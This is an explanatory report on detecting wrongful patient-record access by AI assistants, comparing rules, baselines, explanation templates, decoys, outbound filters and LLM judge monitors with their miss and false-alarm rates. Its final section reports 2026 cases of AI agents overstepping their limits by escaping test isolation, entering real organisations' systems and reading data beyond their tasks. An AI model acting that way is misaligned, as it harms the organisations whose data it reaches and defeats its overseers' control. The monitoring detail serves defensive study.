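Nobody can read the whole record. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, counted about 4.5 million accesses to patient records in one week at the University of Michigan Health System. The clinic has far fewer, but it still needs a program, called a detector, to choose which accesses a person should review.

A detector can fail by missing a wrongful access or by flagging a legitimate one. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, measures these failures as the miss rate and the false alarm rate. A detector can bring its miss rate to zero by flagging every access, or its false alarm rate to zero by flagging none. The people who answer the alarms mostly care about precision, the share of alarms that point to a real wrongful access. When wrongful access is rare, precision can be very poor even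 if both rates are low.

### Fixed rules and volume limits

A fixed rule describes a suspicious access in advance, and the detector flags every access that fits it. Hospitals often use rules about relationships, such as one that raises an alarm when an employee opens a relative's or co-worker's record. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) observed in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that such rules seem logical, but that researchers had hardly studied whether they find inappropriate access.

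The clinic can write a more useful rule because its log contains the task as well as the notes. The detector could flag any note the assistant reads about a patient the request doesn't name. This rule would have caught the fourth note the assistant read for the nurse's request. It would also flag a legitimate search for every patient overdue for a blood test, so the clinic would need a different rule for tasks that cover many patients.

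Suppose the clinic sets a volume limit that raises an alarm when the assistant reads more than 50 notes in a day for one person. The nurse who has the assistant read 30 notes about her neighbours, on top of her usual 7 or 8, stays under the limit. Lowering the limit to 30 would catch her, but it would also flag any doctor preparing for a full day of appointments.

Rules run quickly and are easy to explain to the person they flag. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, credits them with catching known violations promptly, but they don't reliably catch violations nobody anticipated.

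### Baselines of normal behaviour

A baseline gives each person their own limit. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's activity and flagging departures from it. One of its tests takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of past values and flags a new value $x$ if

$$|x - \mu| > k\sigma,$$

where a larger $k$ means fewer alarms. Suppose the assistant reads 7.5 notes a day for the nurse on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the clinic chooses $k = 4$. Her limit is then 19.5 notes, and the day with 37.5 is far above it. A doctor with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 8 has a limit of 62, so an ordinary busy day doesn't set off an alarm.

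Whatever the distribution of the values, at most $1/k^2$ of them can lie $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean. For $k = 4$, that is one in sixteen. The real share is usually much smaller, but the clinic would have to measure it, because the formula alone doesn't guarantee a tolerable false alarm rate.

Baselines can reveal misuse of legitimate access that no rule describes. Their main weakness is that unusual behaviour often has an innocent cause, as when the nurse covers for a sick colleague. They can also treat misuse as normal. If the nurse was already reading about her neighbours while the clinic collected the data for her baseline, the baseline will include that reading.

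Baselines built from people's behaviour fit AI agents badly. An agent may read a hundred notes in a minute, or start a scheduled job at three in the morning, without anything being wrong. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They warn that older detection systems will flag an AI coding tool just because it runs many processes at once. They recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent before tuning the rules, so the agent runs for a month before its baseline is ready. A new model or a changed prompt may suddenly change the agent's behaviour, and the clinic would then have to build a new baseline.

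Even a good profile of an agent's behaviour may not show whether an access was wrongful. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which studied how to find AI agents that employees run without permission, points out that an agent does what its user asked for, with that user's rights. Its evaluation paired an agent with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that ran the same script and connected in the same pattern to a different remote service. A detector that relied only on behaviour had to flag both or neither.

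The clinic could instead build its baseline around tasks. A request to summarise a patient's last three visits should normally lead the assistant to read three notes. Reading four would be unusual for that task, even though four is a small number for a nurse's day.

### Looking for a reason for each access

Explanation-based auditing searches for a legitimate reason for each access, rather than for signs of misuse, and leaves the unexplained accesses for review. Fabbri and LeFevre developed the method because hospitals grant wide access to records and the reason for a particular access is often recorded elsewhere in the same database.

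An *explanation template* is a database query that connects a patient to the employee who opened the patient's record. The simplest template checks for an appointment between the two. Another checks for an appointment between the patient and a colleague from the employee's department. A query that checks only whether the patient had an appointment with somebody doesn't qualify, because it gives no reason for that employee to open the record.

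The researchers tested the method on the week of Michigan data, which covered about 124,000 patients and 12,000 users. Basic templates for appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses explained 90% of all accesses. But most accesses were repeats, in which an employee reopened a patient's record. The templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first-time accesses. One important reason was that the hospital booked appointments under the doctor's name, so the database didn't connect the patient to the nurse who worked with that doctor.

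To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre inferred which employees worked together. They linked people who opened the same patients' records, giving a link less weight if many others had opened the record too, and used a clustering program to divide the employees into groups. One group clearly matched the cancer centre, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training there that week. They built the groups from six days of data and tested them on the seventh. With the groups included, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses that day.

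If the rate held, that would still leave about 270,000 unexplained accesses a week, far too many to investigate one by one. Some of the explanations are also weak. If the nurse's first look at her neighbour's record was wrongful, every later one will still count as explained under the template for repeat accesses, so reviewers should concentrate on first accesses.

The inferred groups can also produce false explanations. The researchers tested for this by adding invented accesses that paired employees and patients at random. At their preferred level of grouping, more than 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. Random pairs are an easy test, though, because a curious employee may well look up a patient her own department is treating, and the templates would explain that access.

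More data can explain more accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added patients' diagnoses as a source of reasons for access. The research later led to a company called Maize Analytics. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) reports that the company's product filters out 95% to 99% of accesses, but this is the developer's own claim.

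When an AI assistant opens a patient's note, the clinic should be able to explain both why the nurse may know about the patient and why her task required the note. Her task doesn't explain why the assistant opened the note about the other patient with the same surname. If the nurse treated both patients, an appointment would explain the access under the original method, and the detector would miss the mistake. Her request can't be the only explanation either, because a nurse who asks about her neighbour also creates a request.

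### Decoys that no task should touch

A decoy, often called a *honeytoken*, is a false item that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with identifying four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The detector needs to record only whether somebody touched the decoy, and it raises an alarm whenever somebody does. The clinic could add an invented patient to its database, or leave an unused password in a configuration file.

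Decoys reveal only some wrongful accesses. A nurse looking up her neighbour will never open the invented patient's record. Decoys are better at revealing a person or program that copies everything or tries whatever credentials it finds.

An assistant that searches by meaning may also retrieve a decoy during a legitimate search. If the invented patient has realistic notes about asthma, a search for asthma patients may return those notes. The clinic would have to give the patient notes that no ordinary search should match, or raise the alarm only when the assistant opens the full record. It would also have to keep the invented patient out of its statistics and appointment lists.

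Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against attacking agents in a laboratory copy of a records service. In two early sessions, the agent ignored every decoy because the service had a genuine flaw that revealed a working key. Ghifiardi then ran 20 sessions in each of three versions of the service. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions with the flaw and in none of the 20 after he removed it. In the third version, a decoy key replaced the real one. The agent again exported nothing, and the decoy exposed it in 19 sessions.

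All the measurable prevention therefore came from removing the flaw, and the decoy added detection. In another trial, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the decoy key instead, and the service cut it off. Decoys have traditionally produced very few false alarms because people with a proper key don't look for another, but an AI agent may. The experiments used small models and one simulated service, so the exact rates may not apply to a clinic.

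### Inspecting what leaves

Another detector examines the content and destination of an outgoing message and determines whether the recipient should receive it. The guidance that Help Net Security reports includes filters that find and remove personal data from outgoing data.

A filter that flags all medical information would be useless at the clinic, because almost every email to a family doctor contains some. The filter has to check whose information it is. It could search the message for patient numbers, names and dates of birth, and compare them with the patient in the request. In the nurse's case, it might find the other patient's date of birth and hold the message. It would miss that patient's diagnosis if the assistant had mixed it into the summary without identifying details. The filter also can't detect misuse if the information only reaches the nurse's screen, because nothing leaves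 the clinic.

A language model can look for disclosures that have no fixed pattern. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) tested an automatic auditor of this kind on simulated conversations in which another program tried to extract private information from an agent. In two scenarios the auditor caught all 38 leaks without a false alarm, but it missed one leak in each of two other sets of 20 conversations. The samples were small, and the auditor looked for explicit disclosures.

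### A second model that judges the action

The most flexible detector is a second language model that checks whether the agent's action fits the user's request. It can run before the action or on the log afterwards.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge for the company's coding agent. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or what the tools returned. The agent therefore can't persuade the judge that an action is safe, and malicious text in a file can't reach the judge. But the judge may not be able to tell where the agent found a value. At the clinic, it would read the email to Dr Lund but not the four notes behind it, so it could miss the second patient. A simple comparison of patient numbers would catch the error.

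Judges also have trouble with authorisation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models can judge authorisation, using 40 scenarios, each in four versions with different authorisation. PolicyGuard, one of the models tested, gave no valid answer in 67 of the 160 cases.

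Having a judge examine every action is also expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, used a set of rules to select which actions a judge examined, which cut the average number of examinations per run from 8.15 to 2.33. However, the judge can't catch what the rules miss. In two cases, the log identified a browser click only by the button's number, so the rules couldn't be used to identify what the agent had clicked.

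### Results for AI agents

The available tests of these detectors differ so much that their results don't form a ranking:

| Detector | Test set | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judges every action (Zhang and colleagues) | 149 simulated office runs, 81 of them harmful | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Model that judges actions selected by rules (Zhang and colleagues) | The same 149 runs | 72.8% | 5.9% |
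| Judge for a coding agent (Anthropic) | 52 real actions that went too far; 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 83% | 0.4% |
| The same judge (Anthropic) | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out; the same 10,000 calls | 94.3% | 0.4% |
| Decoy key (Ghifiardi) | 20 sessions with an attacking agent | 95% | Not measured |

Zhang and colleagues used only runs that two separate checks had labelled the same way, which probably made the test easier by removing borderline cases. The rules and judge caught 59 harmful runs, but in 14 of them the judge never gave a verdict of harm because its provider's safety system refused to process the material. The researchers counted these refusals as alarms. If they are not counted, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The false alarm rate was also unstable, reaching 24.2% on another set of runs.

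Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' real work, which is more convincing than measuring them on a balanced test set. But 52 harmful actions are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Nine misses out of 52 would be consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

Later tests of the same product gave results that varied widely with the cases used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid testers reviewing the same commands blocked 13.6%. On artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of an independent test, gives a miss rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 19.8% on 253 actions. That test deliberately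 placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An assistant choosing between two patients with the same surname faces a rather similar problem, so the clinic should test a judge on its own difficult cases before relying on a published average.

Detectors, including decoys, generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), for example, describes attacking agents that can recognise decoy systems.

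### Why most alarms may be false

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can be too high. If $\pi$ is the share of accesses that are wrongful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When wrongful access is rare, $\pi$ is tiny and almost every access could trigger a false alarm. People tend to overlook this and judge a detector by its accuracy alone, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

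Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. If the detector flags all 20 and has a false alarm rate of only 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it flags 70% of the 20 records at the same false alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms are true.

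Axelsson also grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 events then produces 100 false alarms a day. There are at most two true alarms a day, so precision is about 2%. He assumed these figures rather than measured them, but the conclusion holds for any installation where intrusions are this rare.

Take a hospital group whose AI assistants make 1,000,000 accesses a day, 10 of them wrongful. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate produces

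$$10 \times 0.9 = 9 \text{ true alarms} \quad\text{and}\quad 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones.}$$

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. Catching all ten wrongful accesses would barely raise that share. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only nine false alarms a day across 999,990 legitimate accesses, a rate of about 1 in 111,000.

Test sets usually contain many harmful cases, which can make alarms look more reliable than they would be where harm is rare. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the runs were harmful, and 59 of the 63 alarms from the rules and judge were true, a precision of 94%. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 1.2%.

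Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more audit data without a matching increase in intrusions. AI assistants may have the same effect. If an assistant reads ten notes to answer a question that a nurse would have answered by opening two, legitimate accesses rise fivefold, while wrongful ones may not change.

The small clinic has fewer false alarms to deal with. Its assistant reads about 9,000 notes a month, so a 0.1% false alarm rate produces about nine. If one wrongful access occurs each month, only about a tenth of the alarms will be true, but someone can check every alarm.

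### Making alarms more reliable

The hospital group can start by having the detector judge each task once instead of judging every access. If its million accesses belong to 100,000 tasks, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per task gives about 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. If the ten wrongful accesses belong to different tasks, precision rises from under 1% to about 8%. However, the false alarm rate may rise above 0.1%, because a task with ten accesses has more chances to look odd than a single access.

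It can also apply the detector to a narrower population. Suppose explanation-based auditing removes 94% of the legitimate accesses and 2 of the 10 wrongful ones, leaving about 60,000 accesses. With the same detection and false alarm rates as before, the detector raises about 7 true alarms and 60 false ones, a precision of about 11%. However, it can no longer find the two wrongful accesses that had a plausible explanation. The false alarm rate may also be higher, because the remaining accesses already look strange. At a rate of 1%, the detector would raise about 600 false alarms, and precision would fall back to roughly 1%.

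Most legitimate accesses never touch a decoy. If 2 of the 10 wrongful accesses touch one, and a legitimate task does so once a day, two out of three alarms are correct, so someone can take each alarm seriously. But the decoys miss the other eight wrongful accesses, so they can't replace the other detectors.

A second detector can help if it uses different evidence. The hospital group has to decide whether to raise an alarm when either detector flags an access or only when both do. Suppose detector A is the one above, which compares each access with the task, and detector B uses a baseline of each person's behaviour and has a higher false alarm rate. If their errors are independent, the results for one day are:

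| Alarm when | Detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flags the access | 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| B flags the access | 80% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Either flags it | 98% | 9.8 | 10,990 | 0.09% |
| Both flag it | 72% | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |

Raising an alarm when either detector fires catches almost all the wrongful accesses but also produces nearly 11,000 false alarms. Requiring both to fire gives a usable list but misses more than a quarter of the wrongful accesses.

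The figure of ten false alarms depends heavily on the two detectors raising false alarms independently. Both may flag the same legitimate accesses, just as two safeguards may miss the same wrongful ones. For example, if a ward takes in patients from another hospital, its staff will have unusual tasks and read unusual numbers of notes. If B flags half of A's false alarms, 500 remain, and precision is only about 1.4%.

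Published results show the same trade-off. Anthropic's coding-agent judge blocks an action only if a quick check and then a more careful one both flag it. The second check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real actions that went too far and from 1.8% to 5.7% on artificial attempts to send data out. Both checks use the same evidence, so a closer look at it can also remove many false alarms.

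By contrast, Zhang and colleagues use a judge that can call an action harmful or merely suspicious, and they count a run as detected after one harmful verdict or three suspicious ones. When the judge examined every action, counting suspicious verdicts as well raised the detection rate from 61.7% to 81.5% and the false alarm rate from 7.4% to 11.8%.

A second detector sometimes adds very little in either arrangement. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic found that people blocked only 6 of the dangerous commands that the judge allowed, while the judge blocked 800 that people allowed. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the judge alone. Requiring both to flag a command would have stopped only 137.

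Whether the clinic should act when either detector fires or only when both do depends on what an alarm triggers. If the software only holds an email and asks the nurse which patient she meant, a false alarm takes a few seconds of her time, so the clinic can act when either detector fires. It should require both to fire before it asks her to explain why she read about her neighbour.

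## What must happen after an alarm, and how fast?

An alarm protects a patient's data only if a person or program acts on it in time. Preventive controls can give them more time, because a control may slow an intruder down even if the intruder eventually gets past it.

### Time-based security

Time-based security, a model that Schwartau presented in *Time-based security explained* (1998), compares three lengths of time. $P$ is how long a safeguard holds an intruder back, $D$ is how long the defender takes to notice him, and $R$ is how long the defender then takes to stop him. The safeguard is good enough if

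$$P > D + R.$$

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop with a plate glass window. A thief with a hammer gets through at once, so $P = 0$. The alarm detects the broken glass in about a second, and thieves assume the police need two minutes to arrive. The thief therefore has 121 seconds in the shop, which Schwartau calls the exposure time. The owner can estimate what a thief could steal in that time and decide whether to pay for stronger glass.

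Schwartau recommends assuming $P = 0$ for computer networks too, because nobody can say how long a firewall will hold. In his example, a detector notices an attack in ten seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a computer takes five, and fixing the problem takes two more. The total exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and a faster detector could reduce it by at most ten seconds.

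*Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (Britain's data protection regulator), gives a timeline of the 2023 attack on Capita, a British outsourcing company. An employee's device downloaded a malicious file at 07:52 on 22 March, and security software raised a high-priority alert at 08:00. By 12:21 the attacker was using an administrator's account. Capita isolated the device at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the break-in. The attacker began copying data out on 29 March and took the personal information of 6.6 million people.

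If the aim was to keep the attacker from gaining administrator access, $P$ was about four and a half hours and $D$ was eight minutes. Capita's target was to respond to such alerts within an hour, which would have made $D + R$ about 68 minutes. The ICO thought isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the later stages of the attack, according to Ropes & Gray's *UK’s ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security*.

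Capita's 58-hour response wasn't fast enough to prevent the theft, even though $P$ was more than seven days for that aim alone. When Capita dealt with one device, the attacker already had access to others. $R$ therefore has to include all the time until the intruder can do no more harm, which may be long after somebody marks the alert as handled.

### Slowing an agent down

A clinic can't know how long its permission checks would hold off an attacker, but it can set how fast its assistant reads. Suppose a faulty or manipulated agent reads 50 patient records a second, and the clinic needs 30 minutes to detect the problem and stop it. The agent will read

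$$50 \times 1{,}800 = 90{,}000 \text{ records}$$

in that time. If the software limits it to one record a second, it will read 1,800. To get the same result without the limit, the clinic would have to detect the problem and respond within 36 seconds.

The limit is a preventive control, but it doesn't prevent much by itself. Without monitoring, the slower agent would still read the same 90,000 records in 25 hours. The limit is useful here because it gives the clinic time to notice and respond.

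A rate limit can also delay the alarm. Suppose the detector fires after 600 records and the clinic then takes 20 minutes to respond. At 50 records a second, the alarm comes after 12 seconds, and the agent reads 60,600 records in total. At one record a second, the alarm comes after ten minutes, but the agent reads only 1,800. The limit still helps because the agent reads most of the records during the response.

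The clinic would have to apply the limit to all of the agent's sessions together, since ten sessions each reading one record a second would read ten records a second. The limit would also slow legitimate work. A report on 20,000 patients would take more than five and a half hours, so the clinic might allow a faster rate for jobs that somebody has approved in advance. The limit would not prevent the email to Dr Lund, which needed only one wrong note.

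An article in Cyber Defense Magazine lists bandwidth limits among several ways to slow a breach. Another is to pad important files with extra data, so that copying them takes longer than the defender needs to respond.

### Five responses and the cost of a mistake

The clinic has several possible responses to an alarm, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Response | What happens | What a mistaken alarm costs |
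|---|---|---|
| Flag for review | The assistant carries on, and a reviewer examines the log later | A few minutes of the reviewer's time |
| Require approval | The software holds the action until an authorised person confirms it | A short interruption, or a long one if that person is away |
| Slow down | The software lowers the assistant's reading limit | A large task finishes late, while a small one hardly changes |
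| Revoke the credential | The software cancels the token that lets the assistant act for the nurse | The nurse has to sign in again and restart the task |
| Stop the agent | The software ends all of the assistant's work | All forty members of staff lose the assistant, and somebody has to check the unfinished tasks |

If the assistant uses one shared account, revoking that account's credential cuts off everyone, so the fourth response is as disruptive as the fifth. Revocation also can't retrieve anything the assistant has already read or sent.

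Let $q$ be the precision of the alarm, $H$ the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is true, and $C$ its cost when the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile if

$$qH > (1-q)C.$$

When wrongful access is rare, perhaps one alarm in a hundred is true. A response is then justified only if the harm it prevents after a true alarm is more than 99 times the harm it does after a false one. Asking a nurse to confirm a recipient probably meets that test, but shutting down the assistant for a whole clinic may not. If half the alarms are true, the harm prevented only has to be greater than the harm done.

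When an alarm may be false, slowing the agent down seems a good automatic response, because it does little harm and is easy to undo. If the software in the earlier example cut the agent to one record a minute as soon as the alarm fired, the agent would read only 20 more records during the 20-minute response, instead of 1,200.

The guidance from Amazon and SANS specialists that Help Net Security describes goes further and recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm the problem. The specialists don't expect a warning to stop an agent, though it may stop a human snooper. The guidance also calls for a person to approve actions with serious consequences, however confident the system is. Once something has gone wrong, the operator revokes credentials, blocks outgoing connections, disables tools and restricts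 data all at once, rather than starting with the mildest response. The operator also freezes the agent's state and records more detail.

Somebody has to decide all this before an alarm. Schwartau recommends a table that lists the agreed reaction to each condition, so that an administrator can act first and call management afterwards. He reports seeing companies nearly halt during an attack because they had no such policy. At the clinic, the person on duty at night needs to know whether she may stop the assistant without waking a doctor.

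### Holding an action or reporting it afterwards

The mail server delivered the nurse's email two seconds after the assistant requested it, so an alert sent afterwards would have come too late, however quickly somebody read it. If the software holds each email until a check clears it, a slow check delays the message but doesn't expose the patient.

This matters more for disclosure than for many other mistakes. If the assistant enters the wrong blood pressure in a patient's notes, an administrator can restore the earlier value, although the mistake may still cause harm if a doctor acts on it first. After a disclosure, the clinic can't confirm that every copy of the email is gone or make anyone forget what they read. Capita told the ICO that it had not permanently lost any data, but the ICO pointed out in a footnote that the data's confidentiality had been lost.

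A leaked diagnosis can't be changed the way a leaked password can, so it seems sensible for the clinic to hold outgoing messages that contain patient data. For most changes inside the notes system, it can send alerts after the changes are made. It should also hold some internal changes, such as the removal of an allergy, where a doctor could act on a mistake within minutes.

Holding messages until they have been checked delays every legitimate one, and if too many of these are wrongly blocked, the organisation may turn the check off.

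### The people who read the alarms

Reviewers who see many false alarms tend to dismiss alarms without examining them properly, a problem called *alert fatigue*. The hospital group in the earlier example had about 1,000 false alarms and nine true ones a day. Reviewing each day's alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours, more than ten people's work. Each reviewer would see nearly a hundred alarms in a shift, and about one would be true.

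Figures from real breaches are rougher than this. The blogger Dissent (2014) mentions in *Target ignored its own warning system* that intruders at the retailer Neiman Marcus set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff dismissed as false. The number of alarms alone evidently didn't persuade anyone to investigate.

Capita had too few people to answer its alarms. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it often had one analyst on a shift, and its target was to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour. Alston & Bird, another law firm, reports that Capita failed to meet the one-hour limit in the six months before the attack. Its managers could have seen from those figures that the next serious alert would probably wait too long.

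The best-known case is the 2013 breach at Target, an American retail chain. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which its staff compiled largely from press reports, gives the sequence of events. On 30 November, attackers installed software to move stolen card data out of Target's network, and updated it twice over the next few days. FireEye's detection product raised an urgent alert each time. Symantec's antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. The data began to leave on 2 December, but Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December. The attackers took details of 40 million payment cards and 70 million other customer records.

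Target's staff had seen at least some of the warnings. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, the company said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". The alert had only a generic label, "malware.binary". Two outside experts guessed that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day.

FireEye's product could also delete malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had turned this function off. The same experts said most customers did so because the product sometimes flagged legitimate data and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Turning it off was a reasonable way to avoid mistaken blocking, but it meant a person had to act on every alert. Automatic deletion might not have ended the attack either, since the attackers could have tried again with a different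 version of the malware.

After the first FireEye alert, Target had about two days before the data started to leave. Detection was fast enough, and a third detection product would probably not have helped, because the two existing products depended on the same people to respond. Their failures therefore had a common cause, even though the products came from different companies.

Requiring a person's approval for each action doesn't solve this problem if people approve by habit. In Anthropic's study, for example, the paid testers allowed most of the dangerous commands. The clinic should therefore ask for approval rarely, and show the nurse the specific problem when it does. "This email contains details of patient 5571, but you asked about patient 5520" is much easier to judge than "Allow the assistant to send this email?"

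Organisations can also reduce the number of alarms. An industry standard that the ICO cites calls for adjusting alert thresholds at least once a month. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends combining related events and adding context, so that analysts don't have to judge each alert alone. But it also advises treating minor malware alerts as urgent, because criminals who break in now often pass the access to a second group almost immediately. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Treating minor alerts as urgent without first removing false alarms would increase analysts' workload.

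The clinic can check whether its reviewers are coping by occasionally staging a wrongful access without warning them and measuring how long they take to stop the assistant. This time is the figure it needs for $R$.

### How long intrusions go unnoticed

The latest published figures for how long breaches in general go undetected vary widely. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that sells incident response services, reports that the targeted attacks its consultants investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated a company.

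IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), produced with the Ponemon Institute, covers 602 breached organisations. They took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM also sells security products, so both publishers benefit if readers worry about slow detection.

The two figures may be consistent, because a few very long intrusions raise an average much more than a median, and the publishers studied different sets of breaches. Neither figure can include intrusions that nobody has found, so both probably understate how long wrongful access lasts. Both also describe breaches of whole organisations, so neither is a good estimate of how quickly a clinic would notice its assistant reading the wrong notes.

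Mandiant also recorded how organisations first learned of an intrusion. They found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals demand payment, the attacker was the first to tell the victim 44% of the time.

An organisation that discovers an intrusion late may have no record of how the intruder got in or what they took. Mandiant reports that intrusions using the stealthy malware BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days.

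### Why the 72-hour rule depends on detection

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

The 72 hours can't sensibly start until the organisation knows there is something to report, so the rule limits only the delay after discovery. The period never starts if the organisation doesn't notice the breach, and an organisation that takes 183 days to identify one can report it on day 186 and still meet the deadline.

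Notification also comes too late to prevent the disclosure. Capita reported to the ICO on the evening of 31 March, about 57 hours after it declared a major incident, but the attacker had already taken the data. Notification can still help people protect themselves against fraud. Capita offered a year of credit monitoring, which more than 260,000 people activated, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). That is about 4% of the people whose data was stolen.

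A shorter reporting deadline also doesn't help if an organisation fails to detect the incident. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, asks organisations to report incidents within six hours, but according to Hindustan Times, the agency warned in October 2026 that organisations whose systems AI programs had entered could not detect the access themselves.

On its own, a notification deadline that starts when an organisation becomes aware of a breach gives it a reason not to look very hard for one. The GDPR's separate duty to keep data secure counters this incentive. The ICO fined Capita £14 million, and the failings it listed included slow response to alerts but not late notification.

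## Who noticed when AI agents reached data they should not have?

The organisations in CERT-In's warning learned of the access only because AI companies told them. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers discovered that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computers, and few of those organisations are known to have noticed. To them, the agents were outside intruders with no permission to use the data. The developers' position was closer to the clinic's because they ran the agents, limited where they could go and kept records of what they did.

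### Four cases from 2026

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, itself noticed an intrusion by OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who objected to OpenAI calling the episode a partnership when Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion.

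After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, Anthropic examined 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network to find hidden information. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

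In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the access at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

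AI companies told CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, that models under test had exceeded their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). CERT-In's advisory CIAD-2026-0049, dated 15 October, concerns Indian organisations.

| Case | What failed at the developer | What failed at the organisation | Who noticed first | Time until the organisation knew |
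|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A previously unknown flaw let agents leave the test environment | Security vulnerabilities | Hugging Face | At most five days |
| Anthropic's tests | A mistake left internet access open | Mostly basic faults, such as weak passwords | Anthropic, in a later review | Three to four months for the earliest case in the July report; at least six for the January case |
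| Medicare portal | The agent ran without the usual safeguards | Non-public files were available without a login | OpenAI, in a later review | 84 days |
| India | Agents exceeded their assigned tasks | Exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions | The AI companies, in later reviews | Unknown |

### Which safeguards failed

Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Apart from the models' safety training, protection depended almost entirely on keeping the tests off the internet. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, left the tests connected to it. A rule like the IAEA's, which forbids running a reactor with one level of protection missing, would have prohibited this arrangement.

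The mistake also weakened the models' restraint. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A single false assumption affected both the isolation and the models' behaviour, like a common-mode failure.

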